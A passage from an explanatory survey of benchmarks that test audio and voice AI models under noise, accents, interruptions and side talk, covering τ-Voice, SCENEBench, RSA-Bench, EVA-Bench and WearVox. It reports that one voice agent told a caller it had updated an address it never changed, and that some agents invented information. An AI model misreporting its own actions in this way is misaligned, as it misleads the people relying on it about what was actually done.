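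Leaving out echo and movement makes a mixed clip easier than a real one, but leaving out the speaker's extra effort makes it harder. One way to keep that effort and still control the noise is to play noise to speakers through headphones while they talk. A collection used in *AVSRBench* (2026) contains speech recorded this way, with the noise at 80 decibels. The microphone picked up only the voice, so a tester can add noise afterwards at any speech-to-noise ratio.

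### Irrelevant audio added to text problems

Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, tested six open models with audio that was irrelevant to the questions. The models received the questions as text, so the added sound couldn't cover any words. The questions came from three benchmarks, covering school arithmetic, school science and exams in many subjects. Each model answered every question with no audio, with five seconds of silence, with five seconds of synthetic hiss, and with a recorded sound such as rain or an animal call.

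They measured accuracy and the *influence rate*, which is the share of all items whose answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 12 out of 100 answers change from right to wrong and 4 change from wrong to right, the influence rate is 16%. The table shows accuracy for two of the models, with the influence rate in brackets.

| Model and questions | No audio | Silence | Hiss | Recorded sound |
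|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, arithmetic | 79.2% | 79.2% (10.2%) | 78.6% (9.6%) | 77.9% (10.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, science | 77.8% | 77.7% (9.0%) | 77.1% (10.1%) | 76.5% (11.4%) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, arithmetic | 81.2% | 80.2% (13.0%) | 80.3% (14.4%) | 79.0% (14.6%) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, science | 78.8% | 76.3% (15.7%) | 74.4% (16.6%) | 75.4% (16.2%) |

Accuracy fell in all cases but one, by at most 4.4 points. The exception was Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's arithmetic score, which silence left unchanged, although it made about 5% of the answers wrong and corrected as many. Accuracy fell further and the influence rate rose as Li, Lin and Lee lengthened the silence or the hiss from 1 second to 30, and as they made the hiss louder over a range of 40 decibels.

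Silence is a poor stand-in for "no disturbance" because the model still has to process the silent file alongside the question, and a longer file gives it more to process. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on arithmetic, going from no audio to silence changed whether the answer was right on 10.2% of the questions. Replacing the silence with hiss changed it on 5.7%, and replacing the silence with a recorded sound changed it on 8.6%. Comparing rain with no audio therefore measures the combined effect of adding an audio file and the sound of rain. Comparing rain with an equally long silence isolates the effect of the sound but misses any harm the silent file does, so a test needs both baselines.

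Silence can also mean either a file of zeros, which contains no sound, or a recording of a quiet room, which contains a faint hum. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) treats the two as separate conditions when testing speech recognisers.

Many of the changed answers were probably uncertain to begin with, so any extra input could change them, as captions did in MoGround. Four of the six models always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling doesn't explain their changes. When Li, Lin and Lee had Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answer each arithmetic question eight times and took the majority answer, the influence rate of silence fell from 10.2% to 4.3%. An instruction to focus on the useful input didn't consistently help.

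The content of the audio still makes some difference. In *Selective Listening*, Sun, Xu and Dou (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and added a condition with unrelated speech from audiobooks. Speech changed more answers than environmental sound did in all eight comparisons. Environmental sound only moved Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on the exam questions from 67.4% to 67.6%, but it changed 16.1% of the model's answers, and speech changed 18.9%. Reducing the output of one late layer in the part of the model that processes audio lowered the share of answers changed by environmental sound to 12.6%. The audio therefore caused some of the changes, though most remained after this fix.

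### RSA-Bench layers recorded sounds over speech

In *RSA-Bench*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) put the questions themselves into noisy audio. For each of four scenes, they laid one to four short recordings of single sounds over clean speech. Each item has 17 conditions, including the clean version. They tested eleven models on six tasks, including transcription, spoken arithmetic and recognising the speaker's gender.

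The scenes differed widely in difficulty. This table gives the average accuracy of the 11 models on 100 spoken arithmetic problems. The average was 67% on clean speech.

| Scene | Sounds | Accuracy with three sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom | clock, coughing, typing, drinking | 40% |
| Pasture | cows, dogs, hens, sheep | 22% |
| Extreme weather | rain, wind, thunder, wind chimes | 13% |
| Outdoors | children playing, birds, a stream, footsteps on grass | 6% |

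Zhang and colleagues attribute the outdoor result to sounds that resemble voices, such as children playing. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) also found that added human voices did more harm than other noise. But the outdoor scene also includes the continuous sound of a stream, while the classroom's typing and coughing leave gaps in which words can be heard. Testing the sounds of the children and the stream separately would show which does more harm.

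The effect of noise varied as much by task as by scene. With four outdoor sounds, Qwen3-Omni's score for recognising gender fell only from 96% to 89%, while its arithmetic score fell from 91% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise harms reasoning much more than perception, but mishearing could also explain much of this difference. With one outdoor sound, Qwen3-Omni's word error rate on read sentences was 5.7%. If an arithmetic problem depended on six words and the model misheard each with that probability, it would hear all six correctly 70% of the time. That alone would lower its accuracy from 91% to 64%, close to the 63% measured with one outdoor sound. The number six is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a small rate of mishearing can greatly reduce accuracy on a task that depends on exact numbers. Spoken question answering also requires understanding, yet its average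 score fell only from 82 to 68 with four outdoor sounds. Longer passages probably give a model more than one chance to catch the relevant fact.

Zhang and colleagues ran four noise-removal programs on the classroom clips, and all four made Qwen2-Audio's transcription worse. On clips with one background sound, its word error rate rose from 4.2% to between 5.6% and 12.9%. The programs apparently removed or distorted parts of the speech that the model needed.

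RSA-Bench creates its scenes by mixing real sounds recorded in different places. Clips shorter than the speech are repeated, and the speakers don't raise their voices over the noise. The noise levels are set by the number of sounds, not by decibels. The paper's formula matches each sound to the energy of the speech, which would make footsteps on grass as loud as the person talking. If so, one to four unrelated sounds would give signal-to-noise ratios of about 0, −3, −5 and −6 decibels, all very noisy. But according to the paper, the scaling factor was also fixed at 1, which would leave the sounds at their recorded volume and the ratios unknown. Either way, a model's score for "outdoors" can't be taken as the accuracy to expect in a park.

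### SCENEBench compares mixed and natural clips

*SCENEBench* (Iyer, Wang and Koyejo, 2026) tests how well models report background sounds. Iyer and colleagues designed it with a view to describing surroundings to people who are deaf or hard of hearing and monitoring machines in factories. Someone who can't hear a siren needs to be told about it, even when the distraction is a conversation over the siren. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how background noise harms speech recognition. It is relevant here because Iyer and colleagues also tested the same models on a small set of natural clips.

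For its main test of background sound, SCENEBench laid 2,000 environmental sounds over everyday dialogue in two voices, making 4,000 clips. It first asked each model to describe everything it heard, then asked about the background directly if the model had left it out. Every clip also came with a four-option multiple-choice question. The natural set had 20 clips cut from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips from YouTube.

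| Model | Free description, mixed | Free description, natural | Multiple choice, mixed | Multiple choice, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 29.3% | 50% | 60.2% | 90% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 20.6% | 70% | 74.2% | 80% |
| Gemini | 8.6% | 45% | 30.8% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 60% | 8.0% | 70% |
| DeSTA2 | 2.9% | 0% | 24.9% | 40% |
| Average | 13.6% | 45.0% | 39.6% | 72.0% |

If answers to the direct question are also counted, the average rose from 17.7% on mixed clips to 50.0% on natural ones. Iyer and colleagues explain that natural background sounds often came before or after the speech, while the mixed ones played during it. This fits their analysis of errors on the benchmark, where the model had transcribed the speech and ignored the background in 75% of the wrong free descriptions they examined.

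In a second task, by contrast, the models did worse on natural clips than on altered ones. Iyer and colleagues changed the volume of 2,000 environmental sounds so that each seemed to approach, recede or swing back and forth. In free descriptions, the models mentioned the right movement for 9.8% of these clips and 3% of 20 natural clips. When asked directly about movement, they averaged 36.2% on the altered clips and 15.0% on the natural ones. Iyer and colleagues attribute the gap to subtler changes in volume in the natural clips and to the speech in many of them, which the models transcribed instead of describing the movement.

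The synthetic clips made the models look worse at one task and better at the other, so if both results hold, a tester can't correct a synthetic score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Whether the two sets of clips are comparable

The rise on background sounds is too large to be chance for at least three of the models. With only 20 clips, GPT-4o's 60% is compatible with a true accuracy from 38% to 79%, but even 38% is far above the 6.5% it scored on mixed clips. The fall in free descriptions of movement is much less certain. The models gave three right answers in 100 attempts, compared with about ten expected from the rate on synthetic clips, and no single model's fall is distinguishable from chance. When the models were asked directly about movement, Qwen2-Audio fell from 57% to 15% and GPT-4o from 49% to 20%, and both falls are too large to be chance.

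Even a real difference between the sets might not come from naturalness, because almost everything else about the clips differed too. The mixed background clips combined sounds from one collection with dialogue from another, while the natural ones had different sounds, speakers and conversations. Iyer and colleagues chose natural clips with clearly labelled events and cut each to five seconds centred on the event. This favours sounds that stand out, whereas five random seconds recorded in a kitchen would often contain nothing as clear. Some models may also have been trained on AudioSet, as one of the models in Yin and Choi's test was.

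Loudness is another possible cause. The SCENEBench paper describes the mixed clips in one place as keeping their original volumes and in another as having equal levels, and it gives no signal-to-noise ratios for the natural clips. Yin and Choi found that louder backgrounds are easier to identify. Step-Audio 2 Mini, for example, named the scene correctly 29% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels and 43% at −10. A difference of that size could explain part of the rise in SCENEBench, but not all of it.

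GPT-4o scored 8.0% on multiple-choice questions about mixed clips, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so an inability to hear the background doesn't fully explain the score. GPT-4o may often have answered "unsure", which Iyer and colleagues marked as wrong. In that case, part of its rise to 70% on natural clips reflects a greater willingness to answer.

A more basic fault in the movement task is that some of its natural clips may contain no movement. The clips came partly from the same collection of environmental sounds as the altered ones and partly from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Iyer and colleagues looked for stretches in which the volume rose, fell or swung back and forth, but a reader can get louder without moving towards the listener. A model that correctly mentioned no movement in such a clip would be marked wrong. The low natural score may therefore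 be a poor measure of how well models track real movement, such as a passing siren.

Older work on speech recognition had a better design for such comparisons. For *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017), four people read sentences at various positions in an apartment and then read the same sentences in a studio. The researchers measured the apartment's echo at each position and applied it to the studio recordings. Each real clip had a matching simulated clip with the same speaker, words and position, so a difference in errors would point to the simulation. *VoxMind* (2026) has a simpler matched test, in which people and a speech synthesiser spoke the same 150 requests. A voice agent scored 86.0% on the human recordings and 93.3% on the synthetic ones. Only 20 of the human recordings had background noise, and 40 others contained stutters or hesitations,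 so most of the difference probably came from how people talk.

### Whether the models keep their order

Iyer and colleagues conclude that the models ranked in broadly the same order on both kinds of clip. If true, this would help a developer choosing between two models, who needs to know only which is better.

The evidence for background sounds is limited. In free description, Qwen2-Audio went from first to third and GPT-4o from fourth to second. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.5, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Without DeSTA2, which came last both times, the correlation is 0. The multiple-choice order was more consistent, with the same three models in the top three places. For movement, three models each got one answer right and the other two got none, so there was no order to compare.

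A third task gives the claim more support. The models transcribed sentences that switch between languages, first in synthetic speech and then in natural conversation. For Hindi and English, every score fell by at least 18 points in natural conversation, but the ranking stayed the same except that GPT-4o and Audio Flamingo 3 changed places. Gemini came first and DeSTA2 last in both sets. The ranking was less consistent with Mandarin, where Gemini fell from second to fourth, a fraction of a point behind Qwen2-Audio.

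Twenty clips are enough to identify a very weak model, but not to rank four models with fairly similar accuracy. To distinguish reliably between true accuracies of 50% and 60%, a tester would need nearly 400 clips per model, or somewhat fewer if both models were tested on the same clips. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) similarly finds that synthetic speech can rank Turkish speech recognisers coarsely but can't separate close systems or give their absolute accuracy. One synthetic test set was only about as useful as 10 real recordings. Using a small sample of real speakers to help choose the synthesiser and to imitate their voices made the set as useful as 70 to 122 real recordings.

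### Simulated noise in training

Developers also add noise to training data. It is useful if the model handles noise better afterwards, even if no real place sounds like it. The same noise may not be good enough for testing, because test noise has to produce about the same errors as the real sound where the model will be used.

In September 2026, Patel and colleagues compared kinds of training noise by training two speech models, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, to translate spoken English into written Hindi. They trained each version on 50 hours of speech with one of five noise conditions. The simulator in the last row copies a real place's balance of frequencies and slow changes in loudness, then adds short bursts of sound and background chatter.

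| Training noise | Word error rate, SeamlessM4T | Word error rate, Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 57.2% |
| Gaussian noise (a steady hiss) | 44.7% | 62.7% |
| Pink noise (a deeper hiss) | 43.1% | 57.0% |
| Recordings from 12 real environments | 42.9% | 55.6% |
| Simulated environments | 42.2% | 55.5% |

Simulated noise did about as well as recorded noise, while Gaussian noise did worse than no noise. The extra detail in the simulator seems to have helped. In a separate test on noisy speech, SeamlessM4T's error rate was 46.5% when the simulator matched only the balance of frequencies and 44.6% with the full version. Adding room echo raised the error rate from 45.9% to 48.0%, perhaps because the test recordings had different echo or none. The differences in the main table are small, and Patel and colleagues don't state whether its scores come from clean or noisy test speech.

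"Real" noise in this study means recorded noise mixed into clean speech. The result shows that a simulator can replace a library of noise recordings in training, but the study included no speech recorded in a noisy place.

Patel and colleagues trained SeamlessM4T with nine settings of the simulator and tested each version on both recorded and simulated noise. For Hindi, the average error rates on the two tests had a correlation of about 0.87, so a setting that did well on one usually did well on the other. But the rates span only about two percentage points, and because both tests mix noise into clean speech, their agreement can't show whether either one predicts errors on speech recorded in a noisy place. Researchers have made that kind of comparison with real conditions for street images and robots.

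CHiME-4 allows that comparison for speech because it has both real and simulated recordings. In *Scenario Aware Speech Recognition* (2021), a standard recogniser had a word error rate of 11.7% on the real recordings and 12.0% on the simulated ones. With extra information about the acoustic surroundings, its error rate fell to 10.3% on the real recordings but stayed at 12.0% on the simulated ones. A developer with only the simulated test would have seen no benefit and might have dropped the method.

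## τ-Voice: simulated customer calls with noise, accents and interruptions

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on whole simulated customer-service calls instead of single recordings. It gives the agents the same tasks in quiet and disturbed conditions.

### How a simulated call works

The 278 tasks come from an older benchmark in which agents serve customers in writing. They cover retail orders (114 tasks), flights (50) and telephone accounts (114). The caller has a goal and a few facts. The agent has company rules and some tools, which are functions that look up or change database records.

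In one retail task, a customer called Mei Patel wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for the easiest one available and correct an address she mistyped. She can't remember her email address, so the agent has to find her account by name and postcode. It then has to make four changes to the database: the address in her profile, the address on each of two orders, and the puzzle.

The call advances in steps of 200 milliseconds. OpenAI's text model GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, including "um" and false starts, and a speech synthesiser from ElevenLabs speaks them. Another program adds background sound and degrades the result as a telephone line would. At each step the agent receives 200 milliseconds of this audio and returns 200 milliseconds of its own, so both sides can talk at once. The agent measures time by the amount of audio it receives rather than by a clock, so the simulation can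 pause between steps while GPT-4.1 decides whether the caller should wait, speak or interrupt.

At the end of each call, a program compares the database with the correct final state, and a language model checks that the agent told the caller what the task required. Each agent gets one attempt. Ray and colleagues print Mei Patel's call to Google's agent, which shows why the database check matters. The agent told her that it had updated the address on one of her orders, but it had never used the tool to do so. It made only one of the four changes, so the call failed, although someone reading only the transcript might have passed most of it.

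The table shows how the two main conditions differ.

| | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | Two American voices | Five voices, four of them with strong non-American accents |
| Background | None | Conversation, television news or street noise, at about 15 decibels |
| Sudden sounds | None | About one a minute, such as a dog or a car horn, at −5 to 10 decibels |
| Line | Telephone compression | The same, with short gaps and muffled passages |
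| Caller's behaviour | Waits for the agent to finish | Interrupts, murmurs "mm-hmm", coughs and makes asides |

The decibel figures are signal-to-noise ratios. The clean calls contain no distractors, but their audio is still corrupted by the compression of an ordinary phone line, although Ray and colleagues describe it in one place as studio quality.

### Most of the gap appears in clean calls

Ray and colleagues tested voice agents from three companies, all released between December 2025 and February 2026. For comparison, they reported scores for two text models, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, on the written versions of the tasks. Of the two, only GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. The last three columns show the clean score followed by the realistic score.

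| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 45%, 30% | 71%, 45% | 48%, 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 28%, 30% | 48%, 40% | 46%, 36% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 20%, 18% | 28%, 21% | 58%, 40% |
| Average | 85% | 54% | 31%, 26% | 49%, 35% | 51%, 38% |

On average, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks, while the voice agents completed 31% to 51% in clean calls and 26% to 38% in realistic ones. These averages weight the three kinds of task equally, so an airline task counts more than twice as much as a retail one. Google's agent was 54 percentage points behind GPT-5 in clean calls and 59 behind in realistic ones. The gap grew from 36 to 49 points for OpenAI's agent and from 34 to 46 for xAI's.

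Most of the gap with GPT-5 is already present in clean calls, without noise, accents or interruptions, but speech isn't necessarily the cause. The comparison between clean and realistic calls tests the same agent in both conditions, whereas the comparison with GPT-5 is between different models, and GPT-5 can reason without a time limit. The best voice agent was only 3 points behind GPT-4.1 on average, and xAI's agent beat GPT-4.1 by 24 points on telecom tasks.

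*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of speech. It turned written requests from existing benchmarks into audio, kept the original answer key and gave models both versions. The model had to call the right tool with the right details. On one benchmark, Confetti, Qwen3-Omni scored 1.8 points lower with speech than with text, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 4.8 points lower. GPT-Realtime-1.5 is also OpenAI's entry in τ-Voice, where it scored 36 points below GPT-5 in clean calls. Speech probably accounts for more than 4.8 points of that gap, because a long call has more names and numbers to mishear than a single request. But much of the gap is likely due to the model's weaker reasoning.

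### Noise, accents and turn-taking tested separately

Ray and colleagues repeated the retail tasks with one group of disturbances at a time to find out which part of the realistic condition hurt performance. In this table, "noise" includes the gaps and muffling on the line, and "turn-taking" includes interruptions, murmurs, coughs and asides.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
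| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Turn-taking only | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

On average, noise lowered scores by 4 points, accents by 10 and turn-taking by 7. The loss from noise was small largely because Ray and colleagues kept the noise low. At their ratio of 15 decibels, the caller's voice is more than five times the level of the background, whereas the word error rate of the best model Yin and Choi tested rose substantially only at ratios of 0 decibels and below. Results on noise differ across other studies of spoken tool use. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models Laskar and colleagues tested did only modestly worse as the noise increased. *Audio2Tool* (2026) reports a significant decline with chatter, mechanical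 hum and sudden sounds at 15, 5 and −5 decibels.

The three average losses add up to 21 points, but all the disturbances together cost 17. One reason is that a call can fail only once. Suppose accents would spoil 20 calls in 100 and interruptions would also spoil 20, but 8 of the calls are the same. Together they spoil 32 calls, not 40. If the disturbances act independently, the relative robustness figures should be multiplied instead of adding the losses. For OpenAI's agent:

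71% × 0.94 (noise) × 0.84 (accents) × 0.80 (turn-taking) ≈ 45%

That is the score it got with all three. The same calculation also gives the correct score for Google's agent, 30%, but it gives 31% for xAI's agent, which scored 39%.

Accents alone lowered the xAI agent's score by 18 points, but accents combined with noise and turn-taking lowered it by only 10. Overlapping failures can't explain this difference, because a call that fails from the accent alone should still fail when the line is also noisy. Ray and colleagues suggest that noise and turn-taking partly compensate for the accents. A caller who interrupts may stop the agent before it acts on a misheard name, which would fit with xAI's agent scoring 4 points higher with turn-taking alone.

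Chance is at least as good an explanation. The gap between 30% and 39% is about ten calls out of 114, and two runs with the same true success rate would differ by that much roughly one time in seven. Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks twice, and pooling the runs increased the combined loss for xAI's agent from 10 points to 13.2. The pooled figures also imply that OpenAI's agent completed 71% of the clean calls in one run and about 64% in the other. That 7-point difference between runs under the same conditions is larger than the average effect of noise. The evidence for the combined loss is stronger, because the loss was statistically significant for all three agents when both runs were included.

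Combined disturbances can also do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. For example, an agent that can handle either noise or interruptions alone may fail when it asks a caller on a noisy line to repeat a number and the caller talks over the request. None of the three agents showed this pattern, but a developer can't rule it out by testing each disturbance alone.

### The accent test changed more than the accent

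For the accent test, Ray and colleagues replaced the two American callers with five new ones. Their instructions to the speech synthesiser describe age, mood and pace as well as accent. One caller is an American woman in her eighties, another is hurried and annoyed, and a third is meant to sound "like it is coming from far away". Any of these differences could explain the 18 points that xAI's agent lost.

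In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) criticise τ-Voice on this point and vary the accent separately from the caller's personality. Their benchmark, from the business software company ServiceNow, has 213 scenarios about airlines, staff services in healthcare and computer support. They tested 12 systems. Seven were chains of a speech recogniser, a text model and a speech synthesiser. Three were speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce audio directly, as the agents in τ-Voice do. The other two combined the designs.

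Each system handled 90 of the scenarios, three times each, with a French accent, with coffee-shop noise and with both. The chained systems' task completion fell by an average of 10 points with the accent, 10 with noise and 19 with both, so the combined effect here was nearly the sum of the separate ones. The speech-to-speech models' accuracy did not fall significantly with the accent. Their task completion fell by about 4 points with noise and by no more than 5 on average with both.

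One of those speech-to-speech models was GPT-Realtime-1.5, which had lost 11 points in τ-Voice's accent test and 26 in the full realistic condition. Both results can be right, because EVA-Bench used a single accent and its combined condition had no added interruptions, coughs or gaps on the line. But given the difference between them, the 11-point drop in τ-Voice can't be treated as the general effect of an accent.

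Chained systems are affected more, probably because the text model receives only the recogniser's transcript. Across the seven chained systems, accuracy in transcribing names, codes and dates had a 0.93 correlation with task completion in clean calls. Seven systems is a small sample, and a company that uses a good recogniser may also use a good text model. But Laskar and colleagues also found that most failures on their spoken requests came from misunderstood details, such as when a model passed the wrong value to the right tool.

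### Coughs, asides and "mm-hmm"

On a real call, the agent has to distinguish sounds that need a reaction from sounds that don't. Ray and colleagues counted an error if the agent stopped talking within one second of an "mm-hmm", a cough or an aside, or if it answered a cough or an aside within two seconds. They also recorded how it handled real interruptions. The rates below are from realistic calls.

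| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept talking through "mm-hmm" | 85% | 2% | 93% |
| Ignored coughs and sneezes | 34% | 5% | 58% |
| Ignored asides | 45% | 10% | 21% |
| Stopped when the caller interrupted | 56% | 100% | 75% |
| Replied when the caller had finished | 81% | 100% | 91% |
| Interrupted the caller, as a share of turns | 21% | 14% | 84% |

Ray and colleagues' tables show that OpenAI's agent interrupted least, in 14% of turns compared with 21% for Google's, but their discussion of these results says Google's agent had the lowest rate.

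OpenAI's agent stopped for almost any sound, so it got a perfect score on real interruptions and nearly the worst possible score on everything it should have ignored. A test with only one of these measures would rank it first or last. xAI's agent was the best at telling murmurs from interruptions, stopping for 7% of murmurs and 75% of interruptions. But it talked over callers far more than the others did, interrupting in 44% of turns even in clean calls. It still had the highest average task completion, so the database score is a poor measure of how unpleasant the call would have been.

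The scores for asides are harder to interpret. The simulated asides include "Hold on a second" and "Give me a moment". Mei Patel said the latter while the agent was confirming the exchange, and it replied, "Sure, take your time." Ray and colleagues count this as an error because the caller was supposedly talking to somebody else, but a human agent would probably have replied the same way. The asides also contain nothing that the agent could mistake for part of the request, unlike a neighbour's "come at two", which can change a reminder. A misplaced "take your time" usually just delays the call by a few seconds.

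### What went wrong in 91 failed calls

Ray and colleagues had two people review 91 failed calls and look for the first serious error in each. Of these calls, 43 came from 20 tasks that two text models had completed but most of the voice agents had failed in clean calls. The other 48 came from 19 tasks that most of the agents had completed in clean calls but failed in realistic ones. The reviewers agreed on 76 calls and settled the rest by discussion.

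| First serious error | Failures in clean calls | Failures in realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned or acted wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent stopped responding | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

Mishearing was the first error in 23% of failures in clean calls and 33% of failures in realistic calls. It did the most harm at the start of the call, when the agent had to identify the customer. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and they could do nothing else without the right account.

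In the realistic calls, reasoning errors were as common as mishearing, but the way the tasks were chosen makes it hard to tell whether noise caused them. A task was included because most agents passed it once in a clean call and then failed it once in a realistic one. An agent that completes a task half the time will often show this pattern without any disturbance. In EVA-Bench, Bogavelli and colleagues ran every clean scenario five times. GPT-Realtime-1.5 met their standard for accuracy at least once in 71% of the scenarios, but its estimated chance of meeting it all five times averaged 28%. Some of the 48 failures would therefore have happened in a second clean run. Reviewing tasks that agents failed in clean calls and then completed in realistic ones would help estimate how many.

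The simulated caller was at fault in 21% of the failures in clean calls and 10% of those in realistic ones. These shares apply only to the reviewed tasks, but they suggest that τ-Voice somewhat understates what the agents can do, particularly in clean calls. EVA-Bench checks the simulated caller automatically before scoring. In a test with four systems, it reran 12.0% of the calls because the caller had made an error, usually by not following its instructions.

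Other simplifications make τ-Voice easier than a real call. Ray and colleagues say the simulated caller is more patient than a real customer and has a perfect memory, and the database responds instantly. The caller also reads a transcript of the agent's words, so it can't mishear them. All the speech is synthetic and in English, and Ray and colleagues describe their findings on accents as only indicative. Synthetic voices may inflate the agents' scores, since the agent in VoxMind did better with synthetic speech than with human speech.

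Three of the four researchers work at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents to businesses and so has a commercial interest in how buyers judge them. But Sierra has published the code, and the testing company Artificial Analysis has run the benchmark itself. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 38.8% in that run, close to the 35% that Ray and colleagues found in realistic calls.

### Newer agents and human callers

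The March 2026 scores are out of date. Sierra's later account of the benchmark, *𝜏-voice*, reports that the best result rose from 30% for an OpenAI agent of August 2025 to 67% for an xAI agent of April 2026. Sierra attributes the last 29 points to a model that reasons before it speaks, which supports the view that much of the original gap with GPT-5 had little to do with hearing. Artificial Analysis lists what appears to be the same xAI agent, under the name Grok Voice 1.0, at only 52.1%, so scores from different testers may not be directly comparable.

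By November 2026 several agents had passed 67%. The table gives τ-Voice scores from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, along with results from a separate test with human callers.

| Agent | τ-Voice, simulated callers | Other tasks, human callers |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 | 79.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% |
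| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 52.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 93.2% |

The τ-Voice figures appear to come from the original version of the benchmark. A second version has 50 tasks of each kind, uses a newer model as the caller and has only two voices. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. The GPT-Live-1 score comes from a single run.

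The leaderboard has no scores for clean calls, so it can't show directly whether newer agents resist disturbances better or are just better at the tasks. If Phonic 1's 79.9% comes from realistic calls, though, a large loss from disturbances is unlikely. To lose the 14 points that OpenAI's agent lost in March, Phonic 1 would have to score about 94% in clean calls, far above GPT-5's 85%.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) introduced the test with human callers in August. Paid participants speak to two agents without knowing which agents they are. In one task, they order two different pizzas and a side dish for less than $45 including delivery. The agent succeeds if it makes the right final tool call. Calls in which the participant strays from the task don't count.

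The agents' ranking with human callers only partly matches their ranking on τ-Voice, with a rank correlation of about 0.44 across the 22 models and settings that have both scores. Gemini 3.8 Live ranks 19th on τ-Voice and third with human callers. The tasks differ as well as the callers, so the mismatch doesn't show that simulated callers are a poor substitute for people. Ordering pizza takes fewer steps than repairing two orders and a profile, and most agents do it well enough that small differences determine their rank. To separate the effect of the caller from that of the task, people would have to call the agents with τ-Voice's own tasks. Ray and colleagues list studies with human users as future work.

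## WearVox: spoken requests recorded on smart glasses

*WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested voice assistants on recordings of real people, whereas τ-Voice used software to play the callers and took its background noise from files. Participants wore smart glasses with several microphones, which recorded 3,842 requests and conversations in offices, cafés, cars, parks and streets.

### Loose scripts in real places

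Two or three people took part in each session. One wore the glasses, another might stand in front of the wearer and talk to them, and a bystander might speak from any direction. They had scripts, but Lin and colleagues encouraged them to follow the wording loosely so they wouldn't sound as if they were reading. Excluding the translation recordings, which have no location details, about 63% were recorded outdoors and 31% indoors. About 58% have background noise such as traffic, music or construction work.

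WearVox is therefore a staged recording. The voices suit the surroundings and real wind blows across the glasses, but none of the speakers were asking for something they actually wanted. The factual questions come from two published tests for text models, and annotators wrote the other scripts with help from a language model. One example question in the grading instructions is which of two companies has higher earnings per share. Lin and colleagues also chose the noises, which include a lawnmower one metre away. The 58% figure reflects their design and doesn't estimate how often owners of such glasses talk to them in noise.

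Logs of actual use can show what people ask for. In *JOVE-ICE*, Jin, Pi and colleagues (2026) collected 428 requests from wearers of three models of glasses. More than 30% were simple commands to the device, such as opening an app or calling a contact. The share in actual use is probably higher, because the researchers removed duplicates before counting, and people repeat commands like "volume up" more often than most questions.

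Testers can also give speakers an outline instead of fixed wording. For *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 88 people held conversations in Mandarin from an outline of roles and events. The 106 hours of audio contain natural interruptions and hesitations, though the outline still determined what the participants talked about.

### Five tasks, one of which is to stay silent

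In every WearVox task, the model receives written instructions and the audio, and answers in text.

| Task | Recordings | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search-grounded questions | 547 | Answer from search results supplied with the question |
| Closed-book questions | 588 | Answer from its own knowledge |
| Tool calling | 1,125 | Choose the right function, such as the calendar or music player, and fill in the details |
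| Side talk rejection | 582 | Stay silent when nobody is addressing the assistant |
| Translation | 1,000 | Translate a conversation between two people and keep track of who is speaking |

The side talk may come from a bystander, the wearer's companion, or the wearer talking to a friend. The correct response is a code that keeps the glasses silent. The tool-calling task uses the same instructions, so the model has to decide each time whether to act. To catch models that stay silent too often, Lin and colleagues mixed the 582 pieces of side talk with 500 real requests copied from the tool-calling task.

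With that mix, a model that always stayed silent would score 54%, and one that always answered would score 46%. A single accuracy figure also combines two errors that affect the wearer differently. Ignoring a request makes the wearer repeat it, while answering side talk interrupts a conversation. Earlier researchers called the problem "device-directed speech detection" and often reported the equal error rate, the error rate when a system is set to make both errors equally often. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) cites an older system that reached an equal error rate of 5.2% on devices that listen from across a room.

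The side talk in WearVox is a separate input, so a model can wrongly answer it but can't mix it into a request. This task therefore doesn't test for the mistake in the café, where the assistant put a neighbour's "two" into the customer's reminder. The recordings with people talking a metre away are more like the café, but the scores don't show whether the wrong answers contained those people's words.

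### The main scores

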